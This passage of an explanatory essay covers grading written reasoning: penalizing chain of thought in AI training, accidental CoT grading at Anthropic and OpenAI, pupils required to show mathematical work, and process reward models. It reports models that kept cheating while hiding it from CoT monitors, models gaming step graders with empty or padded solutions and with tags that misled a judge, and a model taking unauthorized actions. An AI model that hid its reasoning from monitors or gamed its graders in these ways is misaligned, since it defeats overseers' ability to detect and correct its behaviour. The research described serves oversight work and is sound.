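| Share of cheating the monitor caught by the end | nearly all | almost none |

The penalty improved the model's behavior overall as well as changing its written reasoning, but the monitor now detected almost none of the cheating that remained. A developer without an independent test for cheating would have seen little sign that the model still cheated regularly.

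The researchers also found the early improvement that the simple formula predicts. At first, the penalized model produced more honest solutions than the unpenalized model and no more cheating. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers let both models try each problem up to 32 times and kept the first solution the monitor accepted. About a quarter of the way through training, cheating began to rise quickly among the penalized model's accepted solutions but stayed low among the other model's.

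This experiment is stronger evidence than Google's run because the researchers could measure what the model did separately from what it wrote. But the cheating was simple enough that the models did not need to reason about it at length, and a monitor that also saw their actions would have caught more of it. Baker and colleagues accept that more complex cheating may be much harder if a model can't reason about it openly, although they expect this difficulty to shrink as models improve.

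### Accidents at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic, like Google, has graded reasoning by mistake. In its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, the company disclosed that a technical error had exposed the model's chain of thought to the programs that assign reward in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. The error affected three kinds of tasks: operating a computer's graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. It had also affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

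Anthropic does not know whether the error changed how Mythos Preview reasons. In one test, the model did as well on mathematics problems when a paraphrase replaced its reasoning, so its words seem to have their ordinary meaning there. The test does not show whether the model leaves things out, and Anthropic has little confidence that any leading model gives a complete account of its reasoning.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* points out that Opus 4.6 had also been through a separate error of the same kind. That one affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. Redwood, an AI safety research organization, thinks that reading 100 random inputs to the reward programs would probably have exposed the larger error. If 8% of inputs contained reasoning, the chance of finding at least one in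 100 would be

*1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.98%*

For an error affecting 0.01% of inputs, the chance would be only about 1%. Redwood therefore also suggests an automatic test, in which a program changes only the reasoning in many attempts and checks whether the reward changes.

In the same article, Redwood Research praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding such mistakes. OpenAI then built a system to detect them, scanned its earlier training runs and found that it had made them too. Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that the affected grader scored 1.5% of attempts in the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of several models involved.

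OpenAI concluded that substantial harm was unlikely. The graders gave similar rewards whether or not they saw the reasoning. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, provides a measure that estimates how well someone can detect misbehavior from a model's reasoning, and the models' scores on it stayed fairly constant. OpenAI also repeated the training of another affected model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no effect on the score.

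Redwood mostly agreed, but argued that the evidence could miss a narrow effect. Suppose the model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader marked it down only then. That would involve

*1.5% × 0.1% = 0.0015%*

of all attempts, or 15 in a million. The average reward would hardly change, yet the model might learn to stop mentioning such wishes. Training runs are now so large that even this tiny fraction could exceed the amount of training in most published experiments. Redwood tentatively put the chance that the accident had suppressed something of this kind at 3%.

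The grader's criteria matter as much as how often it saw the reasoning. Google's penalty concerned shortcuts, so it directly discouraged the model from mentioning them. A grader that sees the reasoning but judges only whether a spreadsheet is correct might ignore most of what it reads. It is therefore hard to judge the size of the effect from the 8% and 1.5% figures without also knowing how the reasoning changed the scores.

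### Penalties on the final answer alone

A model's written reasoning may change in training even if the grader never sees it. The research note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* tested this with Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba. The model earned a reward for solving text puzzles and lost part of it each time a particular word appeared in its final output. The reward did not depend on the reasoning, but the note concludes that such a penalty can also make the reasoning less transparent.

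One proposed explanation is that the output depends on the reasoning before it. Suppose an output that uses the penalized word receives a penalty of 1, and the word appears in half the outputs when the reasoning contains it and in a tenth of them when the reasoning doesn't. The average penalty is then 0.5 for reasoning that contains the word and 0.1 for reasoning that leaves it out. Training will therefore favor reasoning that leaves the word out, even though the grader never saw the reasoning.

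A simpler possibility is that habits spread between a model's reasoning and its answers. The same internal connections produce both, so a model that learns to avoid a subject in one may avoid it in the other. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood suspects that Anthropic's models reveal less in their reasoning than OpenAI's, largely because Anthropic's models do not distinguish sharply between reasoning and answers. Greenblatt thinks this has mattered more than the accidents, but presents it as a guess.

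Models can also inherit the effect of a training penalty from other models' transcripts. Anthropic trained Mythos Preview partly on transcripts from earlier models, which had learned from still earlier ones. Some of the earliest models in that chain had an incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Anthropic also filtered some of the transcripts with tools that could read the reasoning, which selects for certain kinds of text even without a reward.

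In Google's comparison run, however, the grader may still have penalized shortcuts it could see in the solutions. If so, that penalty did not noticeably reduce how often the model wrote about shortcuts in its reasoning. Spillover from the answer to the reasoning therefore seems possible but not inevitable, and nobody has published a good estimate of its size in large models.

### The argument for leaving reasoning ungraded

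Supporters of leaving a model's reasoning ungraded think the reasoning is too useful as evidence to risk. Baker and colleagues used GPT-4o to detect two common forms of cheating during the training of what was then OpenAI's most advanced model. GPT-4o caught 95% of cases when given the model's reasoning and actions, but only 60% when given the actions alone. It was worse at programming than the model it was checking, which suggests that people or simpler models might be able to oversee very capable models this way.

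The researchers also argue that developers cannot safely take the early improvement and stop training there. In the experiment, a separate test showed them when hidden cheating replaced honest work, but most real tasks have no such test. They would rather accept a somewhat less capable or more expensive model, a tradeoff they call a "monitorability tax."

Developers can use the evidence in other ways. In its training runs, OpenAI found and fixed the flaws in tasks that had made cheating possible. A developer can also discard suspicious attempts when the model is in use, without training on the result. This can take a lot of computation, since midway through training the unpenalized model often failed to produce an acceptable solution in 32 attempts, but the developer at least learns that something is wrong. If users want to see the reasoning, a separate model can write a summary that follows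 the company's rules, so the original reasoning doesn't have to follow those rules.

Even if developers only repair the flaws that a monitor finds, training may favor cheating that the monitor misses, because the flaws that allow it remain. Baker and colleagues had seen no sign of this effect, but they recommend studying it. Since avoiding all influence on reasoning is probably impossible, they advise developers to avoid strong, direct pressure on it.

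This view has had wide support. In *Reasoning models chain of thought controllability*, Korbak, Carroll and colleagues describe OpenAI's continuing commitment not to put direct pressure on the reasoning of its leading models. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, Zvi quotes the AI safety researcher Jeffrey Ladish, who called the recommendation "wise" and hoped all AI companies would follow it. The accidents at Anthropic and OpenAI show that a company can have this policy and still fail to follow it.

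### The argument for grading it in some circumstances

An older argument for grading the steps is that a model rewarded only for results may learn to get them by bad means. If a grader approves each step, the model should reach its conclusions for reasons people endorse. Baker and colleagues note that the research organization Ought called this approach "safety by construction." They consider the decision to grade steps more complicated now that the reasoning can also reveal misconduct, but they don't reject the practice entirely. Developers might, for example, grade only part of the chain of thought and leave the rest for monitoring.

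Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought*, argue that the effect depends on how the reward for the text relates to the reward for the output. They distinguish three relations:

| Relation | Example | Predicted effect on monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| In conflict | cheating earns reward, but mentioning it brings a penalty | harder |
| Orthogonal | the model earns extra reward for writing in capital letters | no change |
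| Aligned | the model earns reward for sound steps that lead to a better answer | easier |

A reward for capital letters is harmless because a model can write "I WILL CHANGE THE TESTS" as easily as the same words in lower case. The reward would add the same amount to every total in the formula, so the model would gain no new advantage by leaving its plan unstated. Rewards for correct steps in mathematics are the usual example of aligned rewards.

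The Google DeepMind researchers tested their predictions on a coin-flip tracking task and on a programming task in which a model could add a hidden flaw. Monitoring became much less effective when the rewards conflicted, but remained effective when they were orthogonal or aligned. The models also found conflicting rewards harder to learn. This difficulty may explain why some earlier experiments found no harm, and it offers some reassurance about brief accidents.

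It is hard to know in advance whether a penalty conflicts with the task. In the coin task, a penalty for long reasoning did, because it pushed the model to abbreviate until a reader could no longer tell what it meant. Few people would expect a length limit to make a model hide anything. A penalty for careless-sounding reasoning might also seem harmless until the model discovers a shortcut that sounds careless when described. The developer would have to know about the shortcut to classify the penalty correctly, and unknown shortcuts are the main reason to monitor reasoning. The framework also assumes that the reasoning is open at the start and contains the important calculation, which is not true of every task.

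It is more useful for ruling out penalties. Penalizing a model for mentioning a shortcut that still earns reward is a clear conflict, and neither side of the debate recommends it.

Another way to avoid the conflict is to remove the task reward. When early versions of Mythos Preview took actions beyond what users had authorized, Anthropic added training exercises that rewarded the model only for avoiding such behavior, not for finishing the task. In the formula, a silent violation then earns no more reward than honest conduct. Some exercises began after the model had apparently done something wrong, and trained it to admit this and avoid making things worse. Anthropic designed the exercises to differ from its tests of the model's conduct, so that an improvement on those tests would be more likely to reflect a general change. But the model still spends most of its training on tasks that reward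 success, where a shortcut can still increase the reward.

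## Pupils who must write out or explain their work

Teachers often require pupils to show how they reached an answer. Psychologists who ask for strategy reports usually hope the request won't change how people calculate, but teachers hope it will. Marian Hickendorff, Marije Fagginger Auer and Cornelis van Putten of Leiden University have studied whether it does, using divisions such as 850÷25 that pupils can solve on paper or in their heads.

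Dutch schools had largely replaced traditional long division with a scheme in which pupils subtract convenient multiples of the divisor. On the national tests of 1997 and 2004, sixth graders' use of long division fell, but use of the new scheme did not rise to match. Instead, more pupils wrote down nothing except an answer, and these answers were wrong much more often than those with written work. Three common methods for 850÷25 are:

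| Method | Steps |
|---|---|
| Subtracting multiples in a written scheme | 850−250=600, 600−500=100, 100−100=0, which removes 10+20+4=34 twenty-fives |
| Informal repeated addition | 32×25=800, and 2×25=50 more makes 850, so the answer is 34 |
| Simplifying | 850÷25 = 3,400÷100 = 34 |

### Mental and written division compared

Comparing pupils who choose to write with pupils who don't would be misleading, because strong pupils might calculate mentally more often, and everyone might do so mainly on easy problems. In 1997, Siegler and Lemaire proposed the choice/no-choice method to avoid this. In the choice condition, participants pick a strategy for each problem. In each no-choice condition, they must solve similar problems with one assigned strategy. Everyone then uses every strategy on every type of problem, so a difference in accuracy can't be due to who chose which strategy, or when.

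Fagginger Auer (2016), in *Solving multiplication and division problems*, describes an experiment of this kind with 162 sixth graders from 25 schools. Each pupil solved eight divisions in any way they liked, eight similar ones without writing and eight with written calculations:

| Correct answers | Mental | Written |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 60% | 66% |
| Required, all pupils | 53% | 66% |
| Required, pupils below the national median in mathematics | 36% | 56% |
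| Required, pupils above the median | 68% | 74% |

When pupils could choose, mental calculation looked only 6 percentage points worse, partly because they used it more on easy problems. They solved 56% of problems like 47÷2 mentally but only 18% of problems like 308÷14. When they had no choice, the gap was 13 points.

Having to write also seems to have changed which methods pupils used. When they had to work mentally, they followed a standard step-by-step procedure on 26% of problems and used informal repeated addition or subtraction on 43%. When they had to write, they followed the standard procedure on 60% and used the informal methods on 24%. The researchers identified written methods from the page but had to ask pupils about mental ones, so some of the difference may come from the two kinds of evidence. Most of it is probably real, though, because a standard procedure with several subtractions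 is hard to carry out mentally.

A teacher would also want to know whether pupils do better when they have to write than when they can choose. The requirement made little difference to accuracy on problems where pupils had chosen to write anyway. On problems where they had chosen mental calculation, the results on similar problems were:

| Pupils' level | Correct, free choice | Correct, had to write | Time, free choice | Time, had to write |
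|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below the median | 40% | 50% | 33 s | 51 s |
| Above the median | 73% | 69% | 23 s | 44 s |

The weaker pupils became more accurate, while the stronger ones only became slower.

An earlier study found that stronger pupils benefited too. Hickendorff (2011), in *Explanatory latent variable modeling of mathematical ability in primary school*, reports that 362 sixth graders solved nine problems in any way they liked. They then solved four similar problems, and for these they had to write their calculations in a box. Their teachers told them that an answer next to an empty box would count as wrong.

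When pupils had first calculated mentally, their odds of answering the similar problem correctly roughly doubled if they had to write. A pupil with a 50% chance of success would rise to 66%, and one with an 80% chance to 89%. The effect on the odds did not depend on pupils' general level in mathematics.

Pupils who had already been writing did not improve after the warning about empty boxes. This makes it unlikely that the warning helped the mental calculators by making them more careful, or that they improved only because they had practiced on the first nine problems. In both studies, then, weaker pupils who calculated mentally did better when they had to write. The results for stronger pupils differed, and the evidence in the later study that the effect depends on ability was only just statistically significant.

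### Why writing might help

Fagginger Auer suggests that writing frees working memory. In the subtraction scheme, a pupil has to keep track of what remains of 850 and how many twenty-fives they have subtracted. They can write both numbers down instead of remembering them. A strong pupil who can easily remember both gains nothing from this and has the extra work of writing.

A later study did not support this explanation, although it is plausible. Fagginger Auer, Hickendorff and van Putten (2018), in *Training Can Increase Students’ Choices for Written Solution Strategies and Performance*, tested 147 sixth graders with below-average mathematical ability and measured their working memory. They estimated that pupils had about a 40% chance of solving a problem correctly with written work and a 19% chance without it. If writing mainly relieves memory, the gap should have been larger for pupils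 with low working memory, but it was not reliably larger. The test isn't conclusive, because these pupils chose when to write. Writing might also help by slowing pupils down or leading them to use a better procedure.

The study mainly tested whether training would lead pupils to choose to write out their calculations. Each pupil had three individual 15-minute sessions. An experimenter told pupils whether each answer was right and had them retry the ones they got wrong. One group also had to write calculations that another child could follow, and was given a step-by-step plan to help when an answer was wrong. The other group could work however they liked.

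| Answers without written work | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Group that had to write | 35% | 13% |
| Group that could choose | 30% | 17% |

The difference between the groups could easily have been due to chance, and their accuracy improved by about the same amount. Pupils who could choose wrote calculations for 81% of the problems in the first session and 93% in the third. Feedback on their answers may have been enough to persuade them to write, since they had to redo any problem they got wrong. Some may also have thought that the experimenter sitting beside them preferred written work.

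The researchers conclude that more writing led to better performance, but it can explain only a small part of the improvement. The chance that an average pupil solved an average problem correctly rose from 24% to 48%. Across both groups, the share of answers with written work rose by about 18 percentage points, and written work was associated with about 21 points more accuracy. That gives

*0.18 × 0.21 ≈ 0.04*

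or about 4 of the 24 points. Practice, feedback and ordinary lessons probably account for most of the rest. The study had no untrained group of similar ability, so it can't separate them.

None of these studies graded the written steps. Hickendorff's pupils had to write something in the box, and the experimenters in the training study gave feedback only on final answers. The results therefore apply to requiring written work, but grading each line could have different effects.

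### Explaining someone else's answer

Written calculations can help a pupil solve the current problem, while an explanation given after the answer can only help with later ones. Matthews and Rittle-Johnson (2009) trace research on learning by explaining to a 1989 study by Chi and colleagues, in which the students who learned most from worked physics examples were those who explained each step to themselves. Better students may simply explain more, but in later experiments, prompting students to explain often improved their learning in arithmetic, geometry and other subjects.

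It seems to matter whose reasoning the student explains. In 1995, Siegler studied five-year-olds who had not yet mastered number conservation, the understanding that a row of objects keeps the same number when someone spreads it out. All the children had four training sessions and learned after each answer whether it was right. One group received only this feedback, another also explained their own reasoning, and a third explained the reasoning behind the experimenter's answer. According to a summary quoted in Isegoria's *Being asked to explain the experimenter’s reasoning produced considerably more learning* (2021), the results were:

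| What the children did | Correct answers over the four sessions |
|---|---|
| Received feedback only | 49% |
| Also explained their own reasoning | 48% |
| Also explained the experimenter's reasoning | 62% |

Explaining their own reasoning apparently did not help the children. Many must have been defending wrong answers, for example, that the longer row has more because it is longer. To explain the experimenter's answer, they had to look for a different reason, such as nobody having added or removed anything.

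Only the third group did better, and a commenter on the article suggests that this group simply learned to please the adult. That doesn't easily explain the difference, because all three groups could tell from the feedback which answers the adult wanted.

In *Implications of Cognitive Science Research for Mathematics Education*, Siegler recommends telling children the right answer and then asking, "How do you think I knew that?" They still have to work out the reason themselves, but don't waste time trying to justify a wrong conclusion. He also describes an experiment with equations like 3+4+5=__+5. Children who explained both why right answers were right and why wrong answers were wrong learned more than children who explained only the right ones, and did much better on problems that looked different from those they had practiced.

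*What leads children to adopt new strategies?* (2006) found that five-year-olds learned more from logical explanations of an adult's correct answers than from empirical ones. The children compared a whole group with part of it, for instance by deciding whether a picture showed more dogs or more animals. Here, a logical explanation would be that every dog is an animal, and an empirical one would rely on counting both.

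Explaining can improve children's performance without improving their grasp of the concept. In an experiment by Rittle-Johnson (2006), prompts to explain helped children learn and remember a correct procedure and apply it to new kinds of problems, whether or not they also received instruction. But the prompts did not improve their scores on a separate test of conceptual knowledge.

Explaining also takes time. In *Is Self-Explanation Worth the Time?*, McEldoon, Durkin and Rittle-Johnson (2012) point out that in most studies the group that explained and the group that did not solved the same number of problems, so the group that explained spent longer on the material. Pupils might have learned as much by using that time for more problems. In one experiment with 159 second to fourth graders, prompts to explain equations such as 3+5=4+__ did not improve learning more than extra practice did.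 Where explaining does help, part of the benefit may therefore come from the extra time.

McEldoon and colleagues add that pupils' explanations are often incomplete or wrong. They think pupils benefit from trying to make sense of the material, even when they can't put a correct explanation into words. If so, a teacher who marks explanations for correctness or polish may penalize pupils who are learning well.

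### Benny's rules for decimals

Grading only the answers can miss serious misunderstandings. *Benny's Conception of Rules and Answers in IPI Mathematics* (Erlwanger, 1973) describes a 12-year-old whose teacher considered him one of her best pupils. Benny had used a course called Individually Prescribed Instruction (IPI) since second grade. Pupils worked through it alone, an aide checked their answers against a key, and they moved on when they scored at least 80%. Benny had completed more units than most of his class.

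When Erlwanger asked him to explain his work, Benny described rules he had invented. To turn a fraction into a decimal, he added the top and bottom numbers and put in a decimal point, so 2/10 became 1.2. By the same rule, 4/11 and 11/4 both became 1.5, which did not bother him.

To add or multiply decimals, he ignored the points and worked with whole numbers. He then gave the answer as many decimal places as there were in the problem altogether:

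| Problem | Whole-number result | Decimal places in the problem | Benny's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .7×.5 | 35 | 2 | .35 | .35 |
| 8×.4 | 32 | 1 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| .3+.4 | 7 | 2 | .07 | .7 |
| .44+.44 | 88 | 4 | .0088 | .88 |

The rule works for multiplication, because tenths times tenths are hundredths, but not for addition, because tenths plus tenths are still tenths. On a test with eight multiplications like these and two additions, Benny would have scored 80% and passed.

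His reports of his strategies seem to have been accurate, since the rules he described led to the answers he gave, including on new problems. But the rules were wrong. An accurate report can therefore describe a bad method, and in this case the report was the quickest way to discover it.

The answer key made matters worse because some correct answers did not match it. If the key had 1/2 and Benny wrote 2/4, the aide marked his answer wrong, although Benny knew the two were equal. He concluded that his other rejected answers were also right but in the wrong form. When he scored below 80%, he went on what he called "a wild goose chase", looking for a pattern in the key's answers and changing his own to fit.

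Leatham and Winiecke (2014), in *The case of the Case of Benny*, examined 311 references to the Benny study in 253 publications. About a quarter cited it to support the claim that correct answers don't imply understanding. Because the Benny study describes only one boy, it shows that a pupil can progress by giving correct answers without understanding, but not how many pupils do.

In Benny's course, the aide graded only his answers. A teacher who read his steps would soon have noticed his rule for decimals. But if the aide had also checked the steps against a key, Benny might have searched for the expected steps just as he searched for the expected answers.

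### Should schools require explanations?

Some teachers and parents object that making pupils explain their mathematics wastes the time of those who understand the problem, and that the others learn phrases that earn the marks. Supporters reply that a right answer can hide a bad method, and that teachers can't correct a misunderstanding they don't know about.

Benny's case supports the defenders on this last point, because it took an interview to discover his rules. The Dutch studies offer the critics some support. The stronger pupils in Fagginger Auer's study took almost twice as long when they had to write and were no more accurate, and in the training study, requiring pupils to write was no more effective than practice with feedback alone. But those pupils wrote calculations and did not have to explain why the calculations worked.

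In Rittle-Johnson's experiment, explaining helped children solve new kinds of problems. A memorized phrase should not have that effect, so the result is evidence that explanations can be more than recited formulas. But explaining did not improve the children's conceptual knowledge, which suggests that some pupils may have learned to use a procedure without understanding it much better.

None of these experiments compared graded explanations with ungraded ones, so they don't test the complaint directly. A researcher could assign pupils at random to give graded explanations, ungraded explanations or none while they learn to solve equations like 3+4+5=__+5. The researcher could then give them 3+4+5=__+6, where the answer is 6. A pupil who says that both sides must be equal but still adds 3 and 4 to get 7 has learned the principle without applying it. If this happened most often in the graded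 group, the critics would be right about the effect of grading.

### When written work is part of the calculation

Written work is most likely to change a calculation when a pupil can't easily do without it. A pupil dividing 850 by 25 may need to read the remaining 600 from the page before taking the next step. But one who sees at once that 47÷2 is 23.5 can write the expected steps afterwards, which then show only how the problem could be solved. Fagginger Auer's stronger pupils may sometimes have done this, which would explain why they became slower without becoming more accurate. They may instead have calculated on paper and found it slower than working in their heads.

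The order in which a pupil writes might distinguish these possibilities, though the finished page doesn't. A researcher could film the page and look for pupils who write the answer before the steps. To catch pupils who work out the answer first but write it last, the researcher could cover each line once it is finished. Pupils who rely on the written steps should slow down or make more mistakes, while those who already know the answer should continue almost as before.

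Explaining an answer after giving it may still change how a pupil approaches the next problem if it draws the pupil's attention to something new, as the question about the experimenter's reasoning seems to have done. Pupils who are only asked to repeat what they already believe may give an explanation and learn nothing from it.

Unlike a pupil, a language model doesn't change its internal connections when it answers a question, so an explanation it gives afterwards can influence later answers only while the explanation remains in the conversation or if developers use it in training.

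## Rewarding the written steps of a model's mathematics

Process supervision requires a mark for every step of a model's written solution. Because people can't mark millions of steps, developers train a second model, called a process reward model, to imitate human marks. They then use its scores to choose among a model's solutions or to reward the model in training.

### From human marks to a reward

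In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) showed annotators a problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and asked them to find the first major mistake. A major mistake was a step that was false or that the model would have to undo to reach the right solution. Steps before the mistake counted as correct, and the mistake and every step after it as incorrect.

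Lightman and colleagues had people label each step positive, negative or neutral, and stop at the first negative one. The labelers knew the right answer but saw no reference solution, so that they wouldn't favor one method. To qualify, they had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test problems.

A process reward model is itself a language model. It reads the problem and the solution up to the end of a step, then predicts the label a person would give. The probability it assigns to "correct" is the step's score, and Lightman and colleagues multiplied these scores:

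*solution score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ*

Multiplying the step scores slightly favors short solutions. If every step scores 0.95, a three-step solution scores 0.86 and a ten-step solution scores 0.60. Some developers use the lowest step score instead.

The simplest way to use the scores is to have a model write many solutions and keep the one with the highest score, which leaves the model unchanged. The scores can also be used as rewards to train the model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a version in which the reward for each step is the logarithm of its score, so the rewards add up to the logarithm of the product above. Uesato and colleagues had their model write 96 candidates for each step, continued from the one with the highest score, and then trained the model to imitate the finished solutions.

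### Two errors that cancel

Suppose a shop has 3 boxes of 12 pencils and sells 6 pencils. The table shows three solutions, with made-up step scores:

| | Correct | Two errors cancel | One error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 3×12=36 | 3×12=34 | 3×12=36 |
| Step 2 | 36−6=30 | 34−6=30 | 36−6=28 |
| Reward for the answer | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Step scores | 0.98, 0.97 | 0.04, 0.03 | 0.98, 0.05 |
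| Product of step scores | 0.95 | 0.001 | 0.05 |

In the middle column, the multiplication comes out 2 too low and the subtraction 2 too high. Outcome supervision rewards this solution as much as the correct one, but process supervision rejects it at the first step. When only the last step is wrong, outcome supervision shows that something went wrong, and process supervision also shows where.

Under both kinds of grading, a model that remembered the answer 30 could earn full marks by writing the steps in the first column.

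### The first comparisons

Uesato and colleagues trained a model with 70 billion parameters on grade-school word problems. They counted wrong answers and, among the right answers, the share with at least one faulty step:

| Training | How they chose the answer | Wrong answers | Faulty steps behind right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards for right answers | majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
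| Rewards for right answers | grader trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | grader trained on answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | grader trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then rewards from the answer-trained grader | the same grader | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then rewards from the step-trained grader | the same grader | 12.9% | 3.8% |

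Models that had learned from human solutions got about as many answers right as models rewarded for answers, but wrote fewer faulty steps. In the last two rows, the grader trained on steps has no advantage over the grader trained on answers. The grader trained on answers had apparently learned to recognize bad steps anyway, which is probably easier than working out the answer. Its judgments agreed with people's step labels 85% of the time, but with the answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time.

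*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a theoretical account in which this should happen only if right answers depend closely on right steps and the grader cannot predict the result from superficial clues. When errors cancel out, wrong steps can lead to a right answer, which weakens the first condition.

The figures for faulty steps are rough. Where the figure is 19.8%, both raters found a mistake in 7.9% of solutions, and at least one rater found a mistake in 31.7%.

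A faulty step can also contain a correct calculation. One problem asks how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model correctly calculated 3×2=6 and 6×2=12, but explained the second step by writing that "there are 2 days in a day". Some of the improvement in the table could therefore be better wording. Uesato and colleagues warned that written steps don't necessarily represent a model's internal reasoning.

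Six months later, Lightman and colleagues used harder problems and about 800,000 step labels, compared with fewer than 10,000 in the earlier study. Their process reward model chose among 1,860 solutions to each problem and picked one with the right answer 78.2% of the time. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to each, it was right on 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a grader trained on final answers and 61.3% for majority voting. The two graders were trained on different data, but step labels also did better than answer labels in a smaller experiment that used the same data for both.

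They checked the chosen solutions only by their final answers, so they don't know how often faulty steps led to right answers. They also never used the scores to train the model that wrote the solutions. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) takes their success as a sign that feedback on steps can guide models toward more faithful reasoning, but the experiment showed only that a grader can find good solutions among those a model already writes.

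### Step and proof grading in 2025 and 2026

Human step labels are expensive, so *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) tried to automate the labeling. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes newer methods that derive step scores from answer labels, and others that reward good reasoning only if the final result is correct. *VeriGate* (2026) explains that caution is needed because process reward models learn from imperfect labels, and a model trained directly on their scores can exploit their mistakes.

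*H²R* (2026) tested such a restriction by giving no reward for steps when the answer was wrong. Without the restriction, 34.2% of wrong solutions received high step scores, and accuracy fell from about 45.7% to 39.1%. In the pencil problem, the restriction would give no reward to the solution that ends in 28, and low step scores would still penalize the canceling errors.

For proofs, there is often no final number to check, so the written work is what a developer has to grade. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier on proofs that mathematicians had scored 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for minor errors or omissions, or 0 for fatal flaws. The verifier listed any faults and gave a score, and its reward was

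*1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|*

This rewarded correct scores regardless of the reasons given, so the verifier could give a bad proof 0, invent a fault and still earn full reward. The researchers therefore trained another model to check whether the reported faults existed, and included its judgment in the reward. The checking model's average quality score for the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

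The model that wrote the proofs also had to assess them. The proof's score made up 76% of its reward, and the accuracy and quality of its assessment made up 24%:

| Proof | What the model says about it | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | correct, with a sound assessment | 1 |
| Correct | fatally flawed | 0.76 |
| Fatally flawed | fatally flawed, naming the real fault | 0.24 |
| Fatally flawed | correct | 0 |

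The model therefore earned a higher reward for admitting a fault than for denying it. The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. This is strong evidence that grading written work can produce good mathematics. But training rewarded the model for a sound proof and an honest view of its quality, not for describing how it had found the proof.

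Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, graded whole solutions to problems with checkable answers. They focused on right answers reached by unsound reasoning, such as simplifying 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out both sixes. They use "miracle steps" to describe places where the right result appears without following from the earlier steps.

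To see where such results came from, the researchers took a model that had been rewarded only for its answers and had it respond without writing any steps. The right answer was among its 64 most likely candidates for 83% of the problems whose solutions had miracle steps, and for 63% of those whose solutions had other flaws. The model had probably memorized many of these answers, though the researchers note that the evidence is correlational.

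They then trained a copy of the same starting model with a different reward. A grader gave each solution 0 to 10 points against a list of requirements for that problem:

| | Rewarded for answers | Rewarded for whole solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Competition problems with at least one sound solution in 1,024 attempts | 26.7% | 62.6% |
| Miracle steps | 175 | 50 |
| Errors that did not affect the answer | 67 | 118 |

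The model rewarded for whole solutions also got more answers right when the researchers graded only the final answers, so the training improved more than presentation. It made more harmless errors, perhaps because it wrote more steps. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied the requirements and training scores and also judged the results. This overlap could have favored the new method, but a comparison with human judgments showed no such bias.

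Other researchers have had less success. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports trying many ways to reward steps, with three model sizes and two problem sets, and finding none effective. A reward that seemed plausible for linear algebra did not carry over to logic.

### How models exploit step scores

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on competition problems using only the scores of a process reward model. With a reward model called Skywork, the score rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. With another, from Alibaba's Qwen family, the score reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to 0%. By then, the model's entire solution to every problem was "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

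The Qwen grader checks for wrong steps and scores the whole solution by its lowest-scoring step. A solution that attempts nothing contains no mistakes, so a model can score well by writing one.

Other ways of combining scores create other loopholes. Suppose a solution has two steps that score 0.9 and 0.4, and the model adds eight trivial steps that score 0.99 each:

| Solution score | Two steps | With eight trivial steps added |
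|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| Lowest | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Product | 0.36 | 0.33 |

*ScalePRM* (2025) reports this kind of padding when the average step score was part of the reward. Under a different rule, models reduced their solutions to a single step.

These failures come from training on scores, and Tiwari and colleagues' case was extreme. The small model could solve almost none of the problems, so it had little chance of earning reward with correct work, and the reward did not depend on the answer. If the reward had required a right answer, the empty sentence would have earned none.

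A grader can be exploited even when it has the right answer. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a small judge model was given the correct answer to each problem, yet its scores kept rising after accuracy had peaked. The trained model had started adding brackets and web-page tags that led the judge to misgrade its answers. Limiting how training changed the model largely prevented this. Exploits can also look unremarkable. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), models earned reward from their judges with ordinary wrong solutions.

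### Whether graders respond to correctness or style

Tiwari and colleagues conclude that process reward models mainly detect fluent writing. They tested this by editing solutions and measuring the average change in the score, which can range from 0 to 1:

| Edit | Qwen grader | Skywork grader |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the solution | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Make it wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Change the numbers in the question, but not in the solution | −0.85 | −0.45 |
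| Add a false assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Pair it with an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |

The graders' scores changed little with wording and often changed a lot with errors, so on ordinary solutions they do respond to correctness, though unreliably. A grader that takes only 0.2 off a solution to a different question largely misses a basic error. The results for unrelated questions are also unclear, because according to the paper's text Skywork detects them better than Qwen, while these averages favor Qwen.

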